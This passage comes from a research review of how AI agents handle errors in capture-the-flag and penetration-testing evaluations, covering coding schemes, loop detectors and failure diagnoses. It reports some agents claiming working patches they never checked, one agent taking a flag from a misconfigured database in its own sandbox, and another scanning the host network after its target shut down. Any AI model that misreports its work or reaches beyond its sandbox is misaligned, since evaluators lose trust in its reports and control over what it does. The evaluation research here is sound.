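McFadyen and colleagues left their CTF data out of the resubmission analysis too. Every run had oracle feedback, so they had no runs without it for comparison, and the data included only the final submission from each run.

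UK AISI's earlier *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* shows how often agents submit flags when submissions are unlimited. It covers 6,390 runs by nine models on 71 private CTF tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run. The models were released between February 2024 and May 2025, a period that overlaps with the release dates of those in Shanghai AI Lab's test. Newer models tended to submit fewer flags even though they solved more tasks, and the newest model from each developer made fewer improbable guesses than the others. This would be consistent with better agents checking more before they submit, but the study does not report how often a wrong flag led to a later success.

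The same data show how misleading submission counts can be. One model called the submission tool about 60,000 times in 710 runs, mostly to enter a refusal instead of a flag. Submissions made up 80% of another model's tool calls. Replies to wrong submissions also filled some models' memory, which may have made the rest of the run harder.

On TerminalBench, the nearest substitute for a CTF, the late success rate was 27%. There are reasons to expect a different rate on security challenges. An agent can't realistically guess a flag, so feedback probably wouldn't have the large effect it had on Humanity's Last Exam. Agents that know the flag format can also reject many wrong answers before submitting them, so feedback would tell them less. It would matter most for wrong answers that look right, such as decoys.

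A correct verdict can also make a run look like a recovery when it wasn't one. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) describes a DeepSeek V4 Pro agent that repeatedly failed to download the program it was supposed to examine. It then called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag without running the program. A grader that only compares the submitted flag with the correct one would record a success after a series of errors.

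McFadyen and colleagues' two conditions would be fairly simple to run on CTFs, since the grader already exists and only the reply to the agent has to change. The other prompts would need to stay fixed, since they may also affect when an agent submits. For example, an April 2026 update to UK AISI's *InterCode*, the Inspect version of the high-school-level CTF set, added one sentence to the message an agent receives when it stops using its tools, reminding it to call the submission tool. According to the changelog, this may lead models to submit earlier.

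## Record what agents do after an error

Shanghai AI Lab wrote that agents tended to respond to a wrong flag by dropping their approach entirely or repeating it, but did not say how often each happened. To count such responses, evaluators need to set rules for reading the logs before they start.

### A coding scheme

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) labelled 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs by agents that operate websites and desktop programs. For each error, it recorded where the error began, where the agent recognised it, what would count as fixing it, and whether the agent fixed it. The scheme below adapts the paper's rules to CTFs and adds a label for the agent's next move.

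1. Mark the turn where the error starts. It may be a faulty step, such as a misspelt file name, or a wrong line of attack, which starts with the first command the agent spends on it. Further failed tries at the same problem belong to the same error, but an error that comes back after a fix counts as a new one.
2. Before reading on, write down what would show that the agent had fixed the error, such as "the script runs to the end". This keeps the coder from adjusting the standard to fit the outcome.
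3. Mark the first turn where the agent notices the error, either by saying so or by doing something clearly aimed at correcting it.
4. Label the agent's next move, using the table below, and any later moves until the error is fixed or the run ends.
5. Record whether the agent fixed the error and, separately, whether the run reached the flag.

| Move | What the coder looks for |
|---|---|
| Repeat | The agent issues the same command again, unchanged |
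| Repair | It changes a step but keeps its line of attack |
| Change of strategy | It issues a command that only makes sense under a different hypothesis |
| Give up | It stops, or declares that it can't go on |
| Submit a guess | It submits a flag that nothing in the log supports |

Coders should label what the agent does and ignore what it says it will do. If an agent writes "I should try something else" and then runs the same script again, coders should label that as a repeat.

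Repeating a failed call is sometimes the right response. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts tool errors by how the agent should respond. After a dropped connection, the agent should usually make the same call again. If the error message shows that a value is wrong, the agent should change that value, and if it lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user. In the paper's tests, five of six open models retried too rarely, repeating the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases. Coders should therefore also record the kind of error, or they will count sensible retries as failures to learn.

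### Two invented runs

Suppose a puzzle consists of one file containing fa{erlgpa}. The puzzle's maker took flag{pear}, wrote down every second character starting with the first, then added the remaining characters. An agent makes two runs at the puzzle.

| Run | Turn | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Reads the file |
| 1 | 2 | Guesses that every letter has moved the same distance through the alphabet; its script to try all 25 distances crashes on a missing quotation mark |
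| 1 | 3 | Adds the quotation mark and gets 25 lines of nonsense |
| 1 | 4 | Runs the same script again and gets the same output |
| 1 | 5 | Notes that the letters of "flag" are all there but out of order; cuts the text in half and takes characters from each half in turn, but starts with the wrong half and gets lfgap{ae}r |
| 1 | 6 | Starts with the other half and gets flag{pear} |
| 1 | 7 | Submits flag{pear}, which the grader accepts |
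| 2 | 1 | Reads the file |
| 2 | 2 | Guesses that the text is backwards and gets }apglre{af |
| 2 | 3 | Reverses only the part inside the braces, with a script that loses a letter, and gets apglr |
| 2 | 4 | Submits flag{apglr}, which the grader rejects |
| 2 | 5 | Writes that the text isn't backwards and that two strings may be interleaved, but submits flag{erlgpa}, which the grader rejects |
| 2 | 6 | Gives up |

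A coder would find five errors. The moves in the next table begin after the first visible sign of each error.

| Error | Starts | Noticed | Moves that followed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-shift idea | run 1, turn 2 | turn 5 | repeat, change of strategy | turn 5 |
| Missing quotation mark | run 1, turn 2 | turn 3 | repair | turn 3 |
| Halves in the wrong order | run 1, turn 5 | turn 6 | repair | turn 6 |
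| Backwards idea | run 2, turn 2 | turn 5 | repair, guess, guess, give up | no |
| Lost letter | run 2, turn 3 | never | guess, guess, give up | no |

These labels give three rates:

- detection rate = errors noticed / all errors = 4/5 = 80%
- repair rate = errors fixed by a repair / errors the agent tried to repair = 2/3 = 67%
- recovery rate = runs that reach the flag after an error / runs with an error = 1/2 = 50%

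Duan and colleagues' main measure is the share of errors that the agent fixes by any means, which here is 3/5, or 60%.

A count of submissions would miss all three corrections, because the agent made them before it submitted anything.

In turn 5 of the second run, the agent names the right idea but doesn't try it. Under the scheme, this counts as an error noticed but not fixed, and the agent's move counts as a guess. An evaluator who read only the agent's written reasoning might have recorded a change of strategy.

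### Whether coders agree

Some of these labels are debatable. Another coder might say that the agent noticed the backwards idea had failed in turn 3, when it changed its script. At least two people should therefore code a sample of the logs separately and report how well they agree. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which the two coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of labels and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.6.

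In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026), pairs of raters marked which milestones agents had passed in 60 CTF logs, and their average kappa was 0.78. The first logs often took a rater several hours each, and later ones less than an hour. The researchers also had one language model summarise each log and another judge the summary. The best pair of models reached a kappa of 0.72 with the human raters. But when Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement was worse than chance whichever model judged them, presumably because the summaries lost or distorted the evidence.

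Coders would probably agree less often on whether an agent noticed a mistake than on whether it obtained a password, because noticing is harder to see. Duan and colleagues had two language models label every log independently, and three researchers then checked each label. The researchers could see the models' labels, which may have made them more likely to accept doubtful ones.

### How often agents fix their errors

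The agents in Duan and colleagues' logs fixed 725 of their 1,403 errors, or 52%. They fixed 54.8% on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, but the web tasks also used a different model and scaffold. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models in Shanghai AI Lab's test, fixed 45.6% of its errors, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 65.9%. The gap was about the same on tasks where both models made errors. These tasks were not security challenges, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed nearly half of its errors, so it is hard to say that it generally can't correct itself.

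When agents fixed an error, they usually did it quickly, in a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although the slowest fix took 78 steps. They typically noticed the error about one step after making it. In 172 of the 725 cases, they fixed the error without any visible sign of noticing it, so a detection rate based on logs will be somewhat too low.

Agents sometimes failed a task even after fixing every error. They completed 60.0% of the tasks on which they fixed every error, but only 18.0% of those on which they fixed some and 20.6% of those on which they fixed none. One unfixed error can be enough to block a task. Harder tasks probably also produce more errors, so task difficulty may explain part of the difference. Some errors don't matter, since agents completed some tasks without fixing any.

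### Repetition and stagnation detectors

Labelling logs by hand is too slow for thousands of runs, so evaluators also use simple programs that search the logs for signs of trouble. In mid-2025, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes that includes UK AISI, tried two such detectors. Its *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) reports on them. For its cyber tests, the network ran two open models, which it calls Model E and Model F, on *Cybench* and InterCode, with ten runs per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

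The *repetition detector* flags a run if the agent makes the same tool call with identical arguments for three or more turns in a row. It flagged 12.4% of Model F's runs and 28.9% of Model E's.

The *stagnation detector* compares the agent's written reasoning in successive turns and flags a run if two steps are more than 75% alike. It flagged 3.6% of Model F's runs and 55.3% of Model E's. The measure is Jaccard similarity, which in its common form compares the sets of words in two texts:

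J(A, B) = words that appear in both / words that appear in either

Both detectors miss agents that are stuck in less obvious ways. The repetition detector would not flag the invented agent's two runs of the same script, an agent that alternates between two failing commands, or one that changes a single character each time. The stagnation detector does not notice when an agent rewords an old idea. "Try another letter shift" and "rotate the alphabet by a different amount" share no words, so their similarity is zero.

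They also flag agents that are doing nothing wrong. Suppose an agent tries letter shifts one at a time and writes "The output is nonsense, so I will try a shift of four", then the same sentence with "five". The two sentences share 11 of their 13 distinct words, a similarity of 85%, but the agent is searching systematically. The network's own example of repetition is an agent that typed HEAD NORTH three times, which looks like a move in a text game, where going north three times may be right.

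The network's example of stagnation is also ambiguous. In two successive turns, the agent wrote that it was giving up because the system did not respond to its tool calls, and it included the text of a call to the "give up" tool. The agent was repeating itself, but it had already decided to stop, and the call apparently did not end the run. If many of Model E's flagged runs were like this, the 55.3% reflects the scaffold or the format of the model's tool calls as much as its reasoning.

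Model E had more flags than Model F but also solved more challenges. In a set of baseline runs at a slightly higher temperature, Model E solved 67.5% of InterCode and 10.5% of *Cybench*, while Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. One reason may be that Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs and Model E in fewer than 10%. Model E worked until it hit the token limit in about 81% of its failed *Cybench* runs, compared with 19% for Model F. An agent that gives up early has fewer turns in which to repeat itself. Evaluators who compare models should therefore report flags per turn, or count flags only in the same number of early turns of every run, such as the first 50.

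### Stricter and wider rules

A detector can avoid some false flags by comparing outputs as well as calls. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as a repeat only if an earlier step had both the same call and the same result. An agent that checks a server every minute until it responds would not be flagged on the successful check, and three identical moves in a game would count as new steps if the scenery changed. The rule also ignores differences in formatting and catches repeats that are far apart, but it would miss a repeated failing command if the output includes the current time. OpenHands, an open-source scaffold for coding agents, uses a narrower version that treats an agent as stuck after four identical calls in a row with identical results.

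*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a detector that looks for identical calls among an agent's last 20, even if other calls came between them. This catches an agent that alternates between two failing commands, but it could also flag one that sensibly reruns the same test after every edit.

Chen and colleagues found that 59.5% of runs with at least one repeat failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one, across six models whose older history the scaffold had summarised. But hard tasks lead to both repeats and failures, which may explain some of the difference.

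Recording what happens after a repeat is more informative. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), in which models navigate between Wikipedia pages, reports how often a model returns to a page it has already visited and how often it then recovers. On easy tasks, Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of runs and recovered in 62% of those. On hard tasks, no model recovered in more than 12%. How well a model appears to escape loops can therefore depend on the difficulty of its tasks.

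Agents may also repeat a failed action less often than one would expect from the idea of a stuck agent. *Agent-Diff* (2026) sorted agents' responses to errors in business software into 13 strategies. Among 3,625 runs with some attempt at recovery, agents retried the same action in 12.1%, looked up the correct value in 79.8%, and broke the task into smaller steps in 86.8%. A run could include several strategies. Business software often returns clear error messages, but CTF challenges may not.

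### Security agents that stall or stop

Al-Kaswan and colleagues' raters graded runs from DeepRed, a benchmark of ten CTF challenges that each target a complete virtual machine. Each of ten models attempted every challenge three times, with at most 60 steps per run. Since agents rarely finish such challenges, DeepRed gives partial credit for milestones taken from published solutions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best, reaching 35% of the milestones on average, and the next model reached 22%.

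Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost. Some gave up early, while others kept repeating failing commands or started over several times. Although files stayed on the machine throughout the run, agents rarely saved intermediate results, so they often had to redo earlier work. Al-Kaswan and colleagues noticed these patterns while grading logs by hand and do not say how common each one was.

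This resembles Shanghai AI Lab's finding, but the order of the milestones could also explain it. The order is fixed, and the early milestones, such as finding out which services a machine runs, are usually easier. An agent that corrected its mistakes well but lacked the skills for the later stages would therefore also make most of its progress early. DeepRed left out models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens, so its results provide little evidence about the most expensive models of the time, which were often the strongest.

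An older study, *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025), looked more closely at what happens when an agent's first idea fails. It ran GPT-4 Turbo in its own scaffold, CTFAgent, once per challenge for up to 30 rounds. The agent solved 73 of 100 InterCode challenges but only 18 of 200 harder ones from a university competition. Of the 182 failures on the harder set, 79 hit the round limit, 67 ended when the agent gave up, and 28 ran out of room in the model's memory.

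When CTFAgent's first approach proved wrong, it sometimes identified the next vulnerability to try but then wrote about irrelevant subjects, such as the significance of CTF competitions, instead of trying it. The agent had apparently noticed its error and had a new hypothesis, so better error detection alone would not have helped. Ji and colleagues do not report how many runs failed like this.

They also found that the early-success pattern depended on the scaffold. With the original InterCode scaffold, the model solved no challenges after the fourth round, while CTFAgent solved some after more than 20 rounds. That doesn't prove that CTFAgent recovered from more errors, because its better tools and added security knowledge may just have let it solve longer challenges. But an evaluator who had seen only the original scaffold's results could easily have concluded that the model succeeds early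 or not at all.

### Claims of success without checking

In a CTF, the grader quickly shows when an agent wrongly thinks it has finished, but this mistake is easier to miss in other security tasks. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to find a vulnerability in an open-source project, produce an input that triggers it, and write a patch. It then examined 200 randomly chosen runs by Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold.

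Some agents stopped after a few failed hypotheses. Others tried arbitrary inputs and made little use of the available feedback, often because they had not understood the code. In some failed runs, the agent claimed to have written a working patch without checking it, or emphasised the steps that had worked and played down the checks that had failed. On tasks without a flag, coders should add "claims success without checking" to the list of moves. This is like submitting a guess, except that the claim may never be rejected.

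Shi and colleagues do not say how often any of this happened. Newer models do much better on the benchmark. Opus 4.5 completed 19.2% of the original 615 tasks with a $10 limit per run, whereas GPT-5.4 completed 65.9% of an enlarged set of 920. This behaviour may be rarer in newer models, or it may persist in the runs that still fail. Another sample of 200 logs would help to find out.

### Agents and human testers

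*Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, a joint project by Irregular and the cloud security company Wiz, compared AI agents with an experienced human tester on ten web challenges modelled on real incidents. The tester had solved all ten beforehand. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved the same nine. When an approach failed, the agents tended to try variations of it, while the human recognised dead ends sooner and tried something different. In the challenge that no agent solved, the answer was in a public source outside the target website, but the agents kept attacking the website.

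In one real security incident, an agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour without finding how the attacker had got in. A human investigator then found it in about five minutes. The agent had started from three web addresses from an earlier search and limited its own search to them. The comparison was unequal, though, because the human had watched the agent fail and knew those addresses led nowhere before starting a much broader search. The incident illustrates how an agent can keep to a bad starting point, but one incident can't show how much better people are at changing strategy.

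The agents could also change strategy too readily. When Wiz Research and Irregular gave them a whole domain to search instead of one website, the agents jumped between sites and were less likely to follow up promising leads. They found fewer flags, and each flag cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. Because changing strategy more often is not always better, coders should note whether the agent had good reason to abandon its old approach.

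Researchers can measure how long an agent stays with an idea. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) compares two versions of PentestGPT, an agent for penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses). The original spent an average of 12.4 steps on a branch before switching and explored 3.2 branches. The new version switched after 5.1 steps and explored 7.8 branches.

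Agents may also rule out the right idea too soon. In *AEGIS* (2026), experts compared agents' decisions with what a skilled tester would typically have done with the same information. One agent rejected possible attacks because of a software version number, though a human tester would usually have tried them. A scheme that covers only errors in commands would miss this, because the agent never issued the command that would have worked.

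Agents may also stop long before a person would. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), the human participants kept submitting vulnerabilities throughout their allotted time, while most of the agents declared themselves finished early, one in under 20 minutes.

Agents occasionally change strategy in ways nobody intended. In Irregular's tests, an agent that had run out of attacks on one website explored its own sandbox, found a database left open by a configuration mistake, and submitted the flag stored there. When the target machine shut down during a DeepRed run, the agent went on working on the host computer and scanned the local network until the researchers stopped it. Coders should label such moves separately, because the first of these runs would otherwise count as a successful recovery.

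## Find out why failed runs fail

A record of what an agent did after an error doesn't show why. An agent that keeps rerunning a failing script may have no other idea, may still expect the script to work, or may have forgotten that it already tried it. The cause determines what would help. If the agent doesn't understand the puzzle, for example, persistence will only prolong the failure.

### Rival explanations

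The explanations below make different predictions about the logs and about what would turn a failure into a success.

| Explanation | What the logs should show | What should rescue the run |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The agent never works out how the puzzle works, in any run | The missing fact, or a better model |
| Misreading the problem | The agent settles on a specific wrong account and explains away the evidence against it | Clearer evidence, or a fresh start |
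| Poor search | The agent commits too early, never returns to alternatives, or explores without acting; some of its other runs succeed | A fresh start, or enough budget to try the alternatives |
| Lost context | The agent finds something and later looks for it again, or acts as if it didn't know it | Better notes or summaries |
| Faulty execution | The agent states the right idea, but its script or input contains a mistake | Closer checking, better feedback or more turns |
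| Obstacles in the test environment | A tool crashes, a command hangs, or the scaffold accepts a failed step as a success | Fixing the set-up |

One of these problems can cause another. Suppose a puzzle's maker wrote the flag in a code that the agent doesn't know. The agent tries one letter shift after another until its memory fills up, and the scaffold's summary leaves out a clue from the first few turns. Someone who read only the end of the log would blame lost context, or poor search if they read only the middle. But a better memory or a prompt to try something new wouldn't have helped, because the agent still wouldn't have known the code. The surest way to test a diagnosis is to supply the one thing that seems to be missing and see whether the failures stop.

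### Where reverse-engineering runs break down

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) scored how far each run got as well as whether it found the flag. It tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 reverse-engineering challenges, 27 from picoCTF, the high-school contest that InterCode also draws on, and 61 from NYU-CTF, a harder collection. All the models worked in D-CIPHER, a scaffold in which a planner directs executors that issue the commands. The usual limits were $3 and 30 planning rounds. Four of the models also ran with three other styles of prompt, and each combination of model and prompt ran once per challenge.

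The scoring scheme has eight stages. Simple rules check the stages that leave a clear trace, such as running a disassembler, which turns compiled code into readable instructions. A language model judges the stages that require understanding. It can't see the flag or the outcome, and it has to quote the log for every stage it credits. A human expert who labelled 15 runs agreed with 53 of the judge's 60 verdicts. In six of the seven disagreements, the judge was stricter.

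The table shows the share of NYU-CTF runs that reached each stage. A run can skip stages, so a later stage can have a higher share than an earlier one.

| Stage | Solved runs | Unsolved runs |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the file type and its protections | 100% | 99% |
| Disassemble or decompile the program | 64% | 82% |
| Understand the relevant branches | 54% | 54% |
| Recognise the core algorithm | 76% | 46% |
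| Name the algorithm | 44% | 21% |
| State the conditions a valid input must meet | 49% | 19% |
| Build a solver | 81% | 54% |
| Produce the flag | 100% | 0% |

Unsolved runs keep up with solved ones through the first three stages and fall behind when the agent has to recognise the algorithm. Benkraouda and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is comprehension, not early exploration or writing the final script.

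The table supports this only in part. Nearly half of the unsolved runs recognised the algorithm, so something later stopped them. At least 35% of unsolved runs built a solver without stating the conditions a valid input must meet, which looks like a failure of understanding, but at least 32% of solved runs did the same. Unsolved runs also come mostly from harder challenges, which could produce much of the gap. Comparing solved and unsolved runs on the same challenge would remove this difference in difficulty.

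On picoCTF, the pattern reverses. The agent recognised the algorithm in 95% of unsolved runs, compared with 77% of solved ones, and built a solver in 92%, compared with 71%. The few failures were therefore usually not caused by an inability to recognise the algorithm. Agents can probably solve many of the easy challenges without a full analysis, and may remember some of the answers. Given only the challenge descriptions, Opus 4.7 produced 7.4% of the picoCTF flags exactly and none of the NYU-CTF flags.

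On NYU-CTF, agents in solved runs tended to move from reading the program to writing a solver, while those in failed runs reread the program and repeated commands. Repetition was the clearest sign of failure, with a Cliff's delta between −0.36 and −0.48. (This is the chance that a solved run had more repetition than a failed one, minus the chance that it had less.) The pattern held for every model, but it doesn't show that rereading causes failure. An agent may keep rereading a program because it hasn't understood it.

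The timing resembles the pattern Shanghai AI Lab described, in which agents succeed early or not at all. Of all solves, 70% came within two minutes and 85% within five. On NYU-CTF, the median solved run took 1.9 minutes and the median unsolved run took 12.2.

### What ended 852 runs and what rescued them

Half of the 852 failed runs ended when the money ran out. In another 25% the agent gave up, and in 19% it reached the limit on planning rounds. Tool errors ended 4%, and 2% timed out or were otherwise cut short.

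These averages combine models that failed for very different reasons. GPT-5.3-Codex gave up in 98% of its failures, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran out of money in 95%. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the round limit in 45% of its failures, and Opus 4.5 had the highest rate of tool errors, at 37%.

Codex had the lowest success rate of the nine models, 44.7%, but reached the most stages on average, so it seemed to be stopping too soon. To test this, Benkraouda and colleagues told it to persist and retried the challenges it had given up on. They also raised the limits for models that had hit them. The counts of rescued failures below are calculated from the rates they report.

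| Change | Failures retried | Rescued | Rescue rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex: told to persist | 47 | 7 | 15% |
| Codex: told to persist and not give up | 41 | 4 | 10% |
| Opus 4.7: $5 instead of $3 | 28 | 4 | 14% |
| GPT-5: $5 instead of $3 | 29 | 3 | 10% |
| GPT-5: 50 planning rounds instead of 30 | 9 | 1 | 11% |

Most of the other runs also used up the larger allowance or hit the next limit. Codex, for example, no longer gave up but ran out of rounds instead. Benkraouda and colleagues take this as a sign that agents lack competence rather than resources.

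They draw the same conclusion about reasoning effort, but the evidence for it is weaker. They report success rates at each setting, not the share of failed runs rescued. On a subset of NYU-CTF, Opus 4.7 fell from 51.7% at the lowest setting to 44.8% at the highest, a difference of about four challenges. The highest setting raised Codex from 24.1% to 34.5% and GPT-5 from 36.4% to 43.6%, although both did worse at a medium setting. Codex's gain is about six challenges, nearly as many as the seven it solved after being told to persist.

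The rescue test also lacks a control, because nobody reran the failures with the old settings. In another experiment in the same paper, Benkraouda and colleagues renamed NYU-CTF challenges that a model had solved and ran them again. Opus 4.7 failed 8% of them and GPT-5 failed 30%. They attribute the losses to a reliance on surface cues, but some are probably ordinary variation between runs. If GPT-5 can lose that many solves in a second run, it could easily solve 10% of the challenges it had failed without any extra money.

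This possibility would mean that the larger budget helped even less than the table suggests. It would also mean that some of the original failures were bad luck, which points to unreliable search more than to a lack of competence.

### The right idea and the wrong file

García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about agents' understanding. They tested 12 configurations of Qwen models, all small enough for a single consumer graphics card, on ten tasks from CyberGym, a benchmark of real software flaws. The agent has to produce a file that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one. Each configuration tried each task three times, and 211 of the 360 runs succeeded. In almost every log the researchers examined, including those of failed runs,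 the agent named the faulty function and stated the right hypothesis. In the failed runs, the agent couldn't turn that hypothesis into a working file.

In 13 of the 36 runs of one image-decoding task, every file the agent submitted had the wrong signature, the few bytes at the start that identify the format. The program rejected these files before reaching the faulty code, and all 13 runs failed. One agent submitted 243 different files with the same wrong first byte, while its written reasoning repeated itself word for word. Another made the same mistake 27 times, then inspected its own file, noticed the byte and succeeded on the 28th submission. Both agents had understood the flaw. Eight other runs failed even though the agent got the signature right at some point.

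The mistake was hard to find because the server returned the same response for a bad signature as for any other fault that didn't cause a crash. More informative feedback might have helped some of these runs succeed, but a better understanding of the flaw would not have.

The disagreement with Benkraouda and colleagues probably comes from differences between the tasks. CyberGym agents received the source code and a description of the flaw, so they started with much of the hypothesis. In the reverse-engineering challenges, agents had to work out what a compiled program did from the program itself. That would explain why the reverse-engineering agents struggled to understand the problem, while the CyberGym agents struggled to build the answer.

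García-Carrasco and colleagues also report a late success rate on security tasks. Of 340 runs in which the agent submitted something, 48.5% produced a valid file on the first submission. Of the 175 runs whose first file failed, 55 (31%) produced a valid one later. That 31% is close to the upper end of what McFadyen and colleagues found outside security, and well above what most readings of the Shanghai data allow. The agents had up to two hours and no limit on submissions.

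The chance of success was 14.8% on the second submission and stayed near 3% from the third onward. Some of that drop occurred because the remaining tasks were harder. First-submission success is also inflated because two of the ten tasks accept almost any file.

### Missing tools, early commitment and misleading clues

The February 2026 study *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* classified 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five penetration-testing agents. The runs came from 104 web challenges, 13 complete machines and a simulated company network with five hosts. Two researchers coded the logs independently, then settled their disagreements.

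| Group | Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gaps (42%) | Missing tool or wrong command syntax | 26% |
| | Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Complexity barriers (58%) | Forgetting earlier findings | 18% |
| | Committing to one path too early | 16% |
| | Poor balance between exploring and acting | 12% |
| | Failing to connect completed steps | 12% |

A failure counts as a capability gap if the agent has the right approach but can't carry it out, and as a complexity barrier if it has the tools and knowledge but searches or plans badly. The split depends heavily on the task. The researchers judged that better tools would resolve 68% of failures on the web challenges, which usually take one to three steps, but only 21% on the company network, where an attack takes five to ten. The overall split of 42% and 58% therefore partly reflects how many runs came from each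 benchmark.

Adding the missing documentation to one agent raised its score on the web challenges from 27% to 38%. This confirms that capability gaps caused some failures, but it removed only about 15% of the failures, far fewer than 68%. Documentation is only one kind of tool support, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, many of these runs may have had a second problem hidden by the first.

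The study attributes all the complexity barriers to agents' inability to judge how hard a path is. In one example, an agent made 47 failed attempts to crack a password and never returned to a clue that pointed to another way in. The researchers' own agent, which estimates difficulty and drops unpromising paths, found the alternative. On another machine, however, the same agent found the right service, which used an undocumented protocol it didn't know how to attack, and dropped it after three failed attempts. Its difficulty estimate could not distinguish a bad path from a good one that needed a new idea.

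The introduction also says that difficulty estimates cut the rate of complexity barriers from 58% to 27%, while capability gaps stayed the same. That would strongly support the diagnosis, but the paper doesn't describe the experiment.

Failure to leave a bad plan was also the most common problem in a reverse-engineering study by Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues, in *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection*. They gave Claude Code, Codex CLI and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro up to three runs at each of 24 challenges from 2025 competitions, and tested the first two agents both with and without a decompiler, a tool that translates compiled code into something like source code. This produced 120 results, including 41 failures. Counting the labels in their results gives these totals (a failure can have more than one):

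| Weakness | Failures with this label (of 41) |
|---|---|
| Sticking to a bad plan | 26 |
| Losing track of earlier evidence | 16 |
| Trusting misleading output or an unchecked hypothesis | 13 |
| Assuming a familiar pattern that doesn't apply | 7 |

Misreading is easiest to see where a challenge's author planted false clues. In one program, the decompiler's output made a decoy function look like the one that checked the answer. Several agents derived a "solution" from this function, although the program never runs it. Claude Code failed this challenge with the decompiler and solved it without it. This suggests that tools can cause misreadings as well as prevent them, though a single pair of results could also be chance.

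The labels don't always identify the underlying cause. On one challenge, no agent found a way to observe the program while it ran, and all five results are labeled as lost evidence. The agents may well have lost track after hours of failed attempts, but remembering those attempts would not have told them how to observe the program. The scheme also has no label for an agent that simply doesn't know how to proceed, so it can't show how common that is.

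### Failures that only look like forgetting

Long runs can make models less accurate by filling their input with old tool output. In a controlled test from the 200-run study, three models received penetration-testing instructions preceded by varying amounts of this output. Accuracy was 94% when the text filled 40% of the model's maximum input, 78% at 60% and 61% at 80%. The models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) are old, and newer ones may do better.

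But an agent can fail a memory test for reasons other than forgetting. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent has to find a value, carry out 2, 8 or 20 intermediate actions, and then use the value. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models in Shanghai AI Lab's test, succeeded in 5 of 15 runs. In nine of the ten failures, it never found the value, which the score alone doesn't show. It succeeded in five of the six runs in which it did find the value.

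Judging from the logs, the agent seemed to be confusing the web services with another kind of service. Shao and colleagues tested this by interrupting the agent after its second command with one of two messages. One explained which service was which, and the other was equally long but irrelevant. Both messages were tested on the same generated puzzles. Across 87 valid pairs of runs, the agent found the value in 95.4% of runs with the useful message and 65.5% with the irrelevant one. It completed the task in 94.3% and 64.4% of runs, respectively. This is much stronger evidence than a label in a log, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the failures largely disappeared.

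Shao and colleagues then repeated the same experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the effect reversed. The new model found the value in 98.9% of runs with the irrelevant message and only 79.1% with the explanation. When it found the value, it completed the task in 36.1% of runs, compared with 97.6% for the older model. The researchers don't know why the new model failed later in the task. A diagnosis that is correct for one model may therefore be wrong for its successor, even with the same task and scaffold.

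Two of their other tasks tested whether agents would change strategy. In one, the agent's preferred route worked in some runs and failed in others, and a six-step alternative was always available. All 30 runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, even when the preferred route failed. In the other, the first route gave an ambiguous result, and the agents generally switched at once, so none of the 20 runs recorded a second ambiguous result. These tasks were probably easier than finding a new approach to a hard CTF challenge, but the results show that models of the Shanghai generation could drop a failed strategy when a workable alternative was readily available.

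### Obstacles in the set-up

Some failures are weak evidence about the model. In García-Carrasco and colleagues' experiment, 17 runs ended because a command didn't return within ten minutes. Shao and colleagues lost 10 of their 552 main runs to faults in their own software, and recorded these separately instead of counting them as agent failures.

Scaffolds can also hide errors from the agent. In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had to move through a simulated company network. One copy of a model planned, and another, the validator, decided whether each step had worked. Validators sometimes judged a step successful just because it had created a file or process. After such a mistake, the agent sees no error to correct.

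Lohrasbi and colleagues chose the run with the most progress for each combination of model, scenario and level of guidance, then used five language models to judge what had held it back. Of the 145 judgments, 124 included the validator or another part of the framework among the causes.

Planning, however, was more often the main cause. Among 23 runs by four models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and the 4.5 versions of Claude Sonnet and Opus), planning received the most votes in 11, faulty execution in six and failure to adapt in two. The other four were ties. Guidance changed the diagnosis, but not in a consistent direction. In the first scenario, agents given an expert's list of subtasks struggled mostly with execution, while agents that wrote their own list struggled with planning. This pattern largely reversed in the second scenario.

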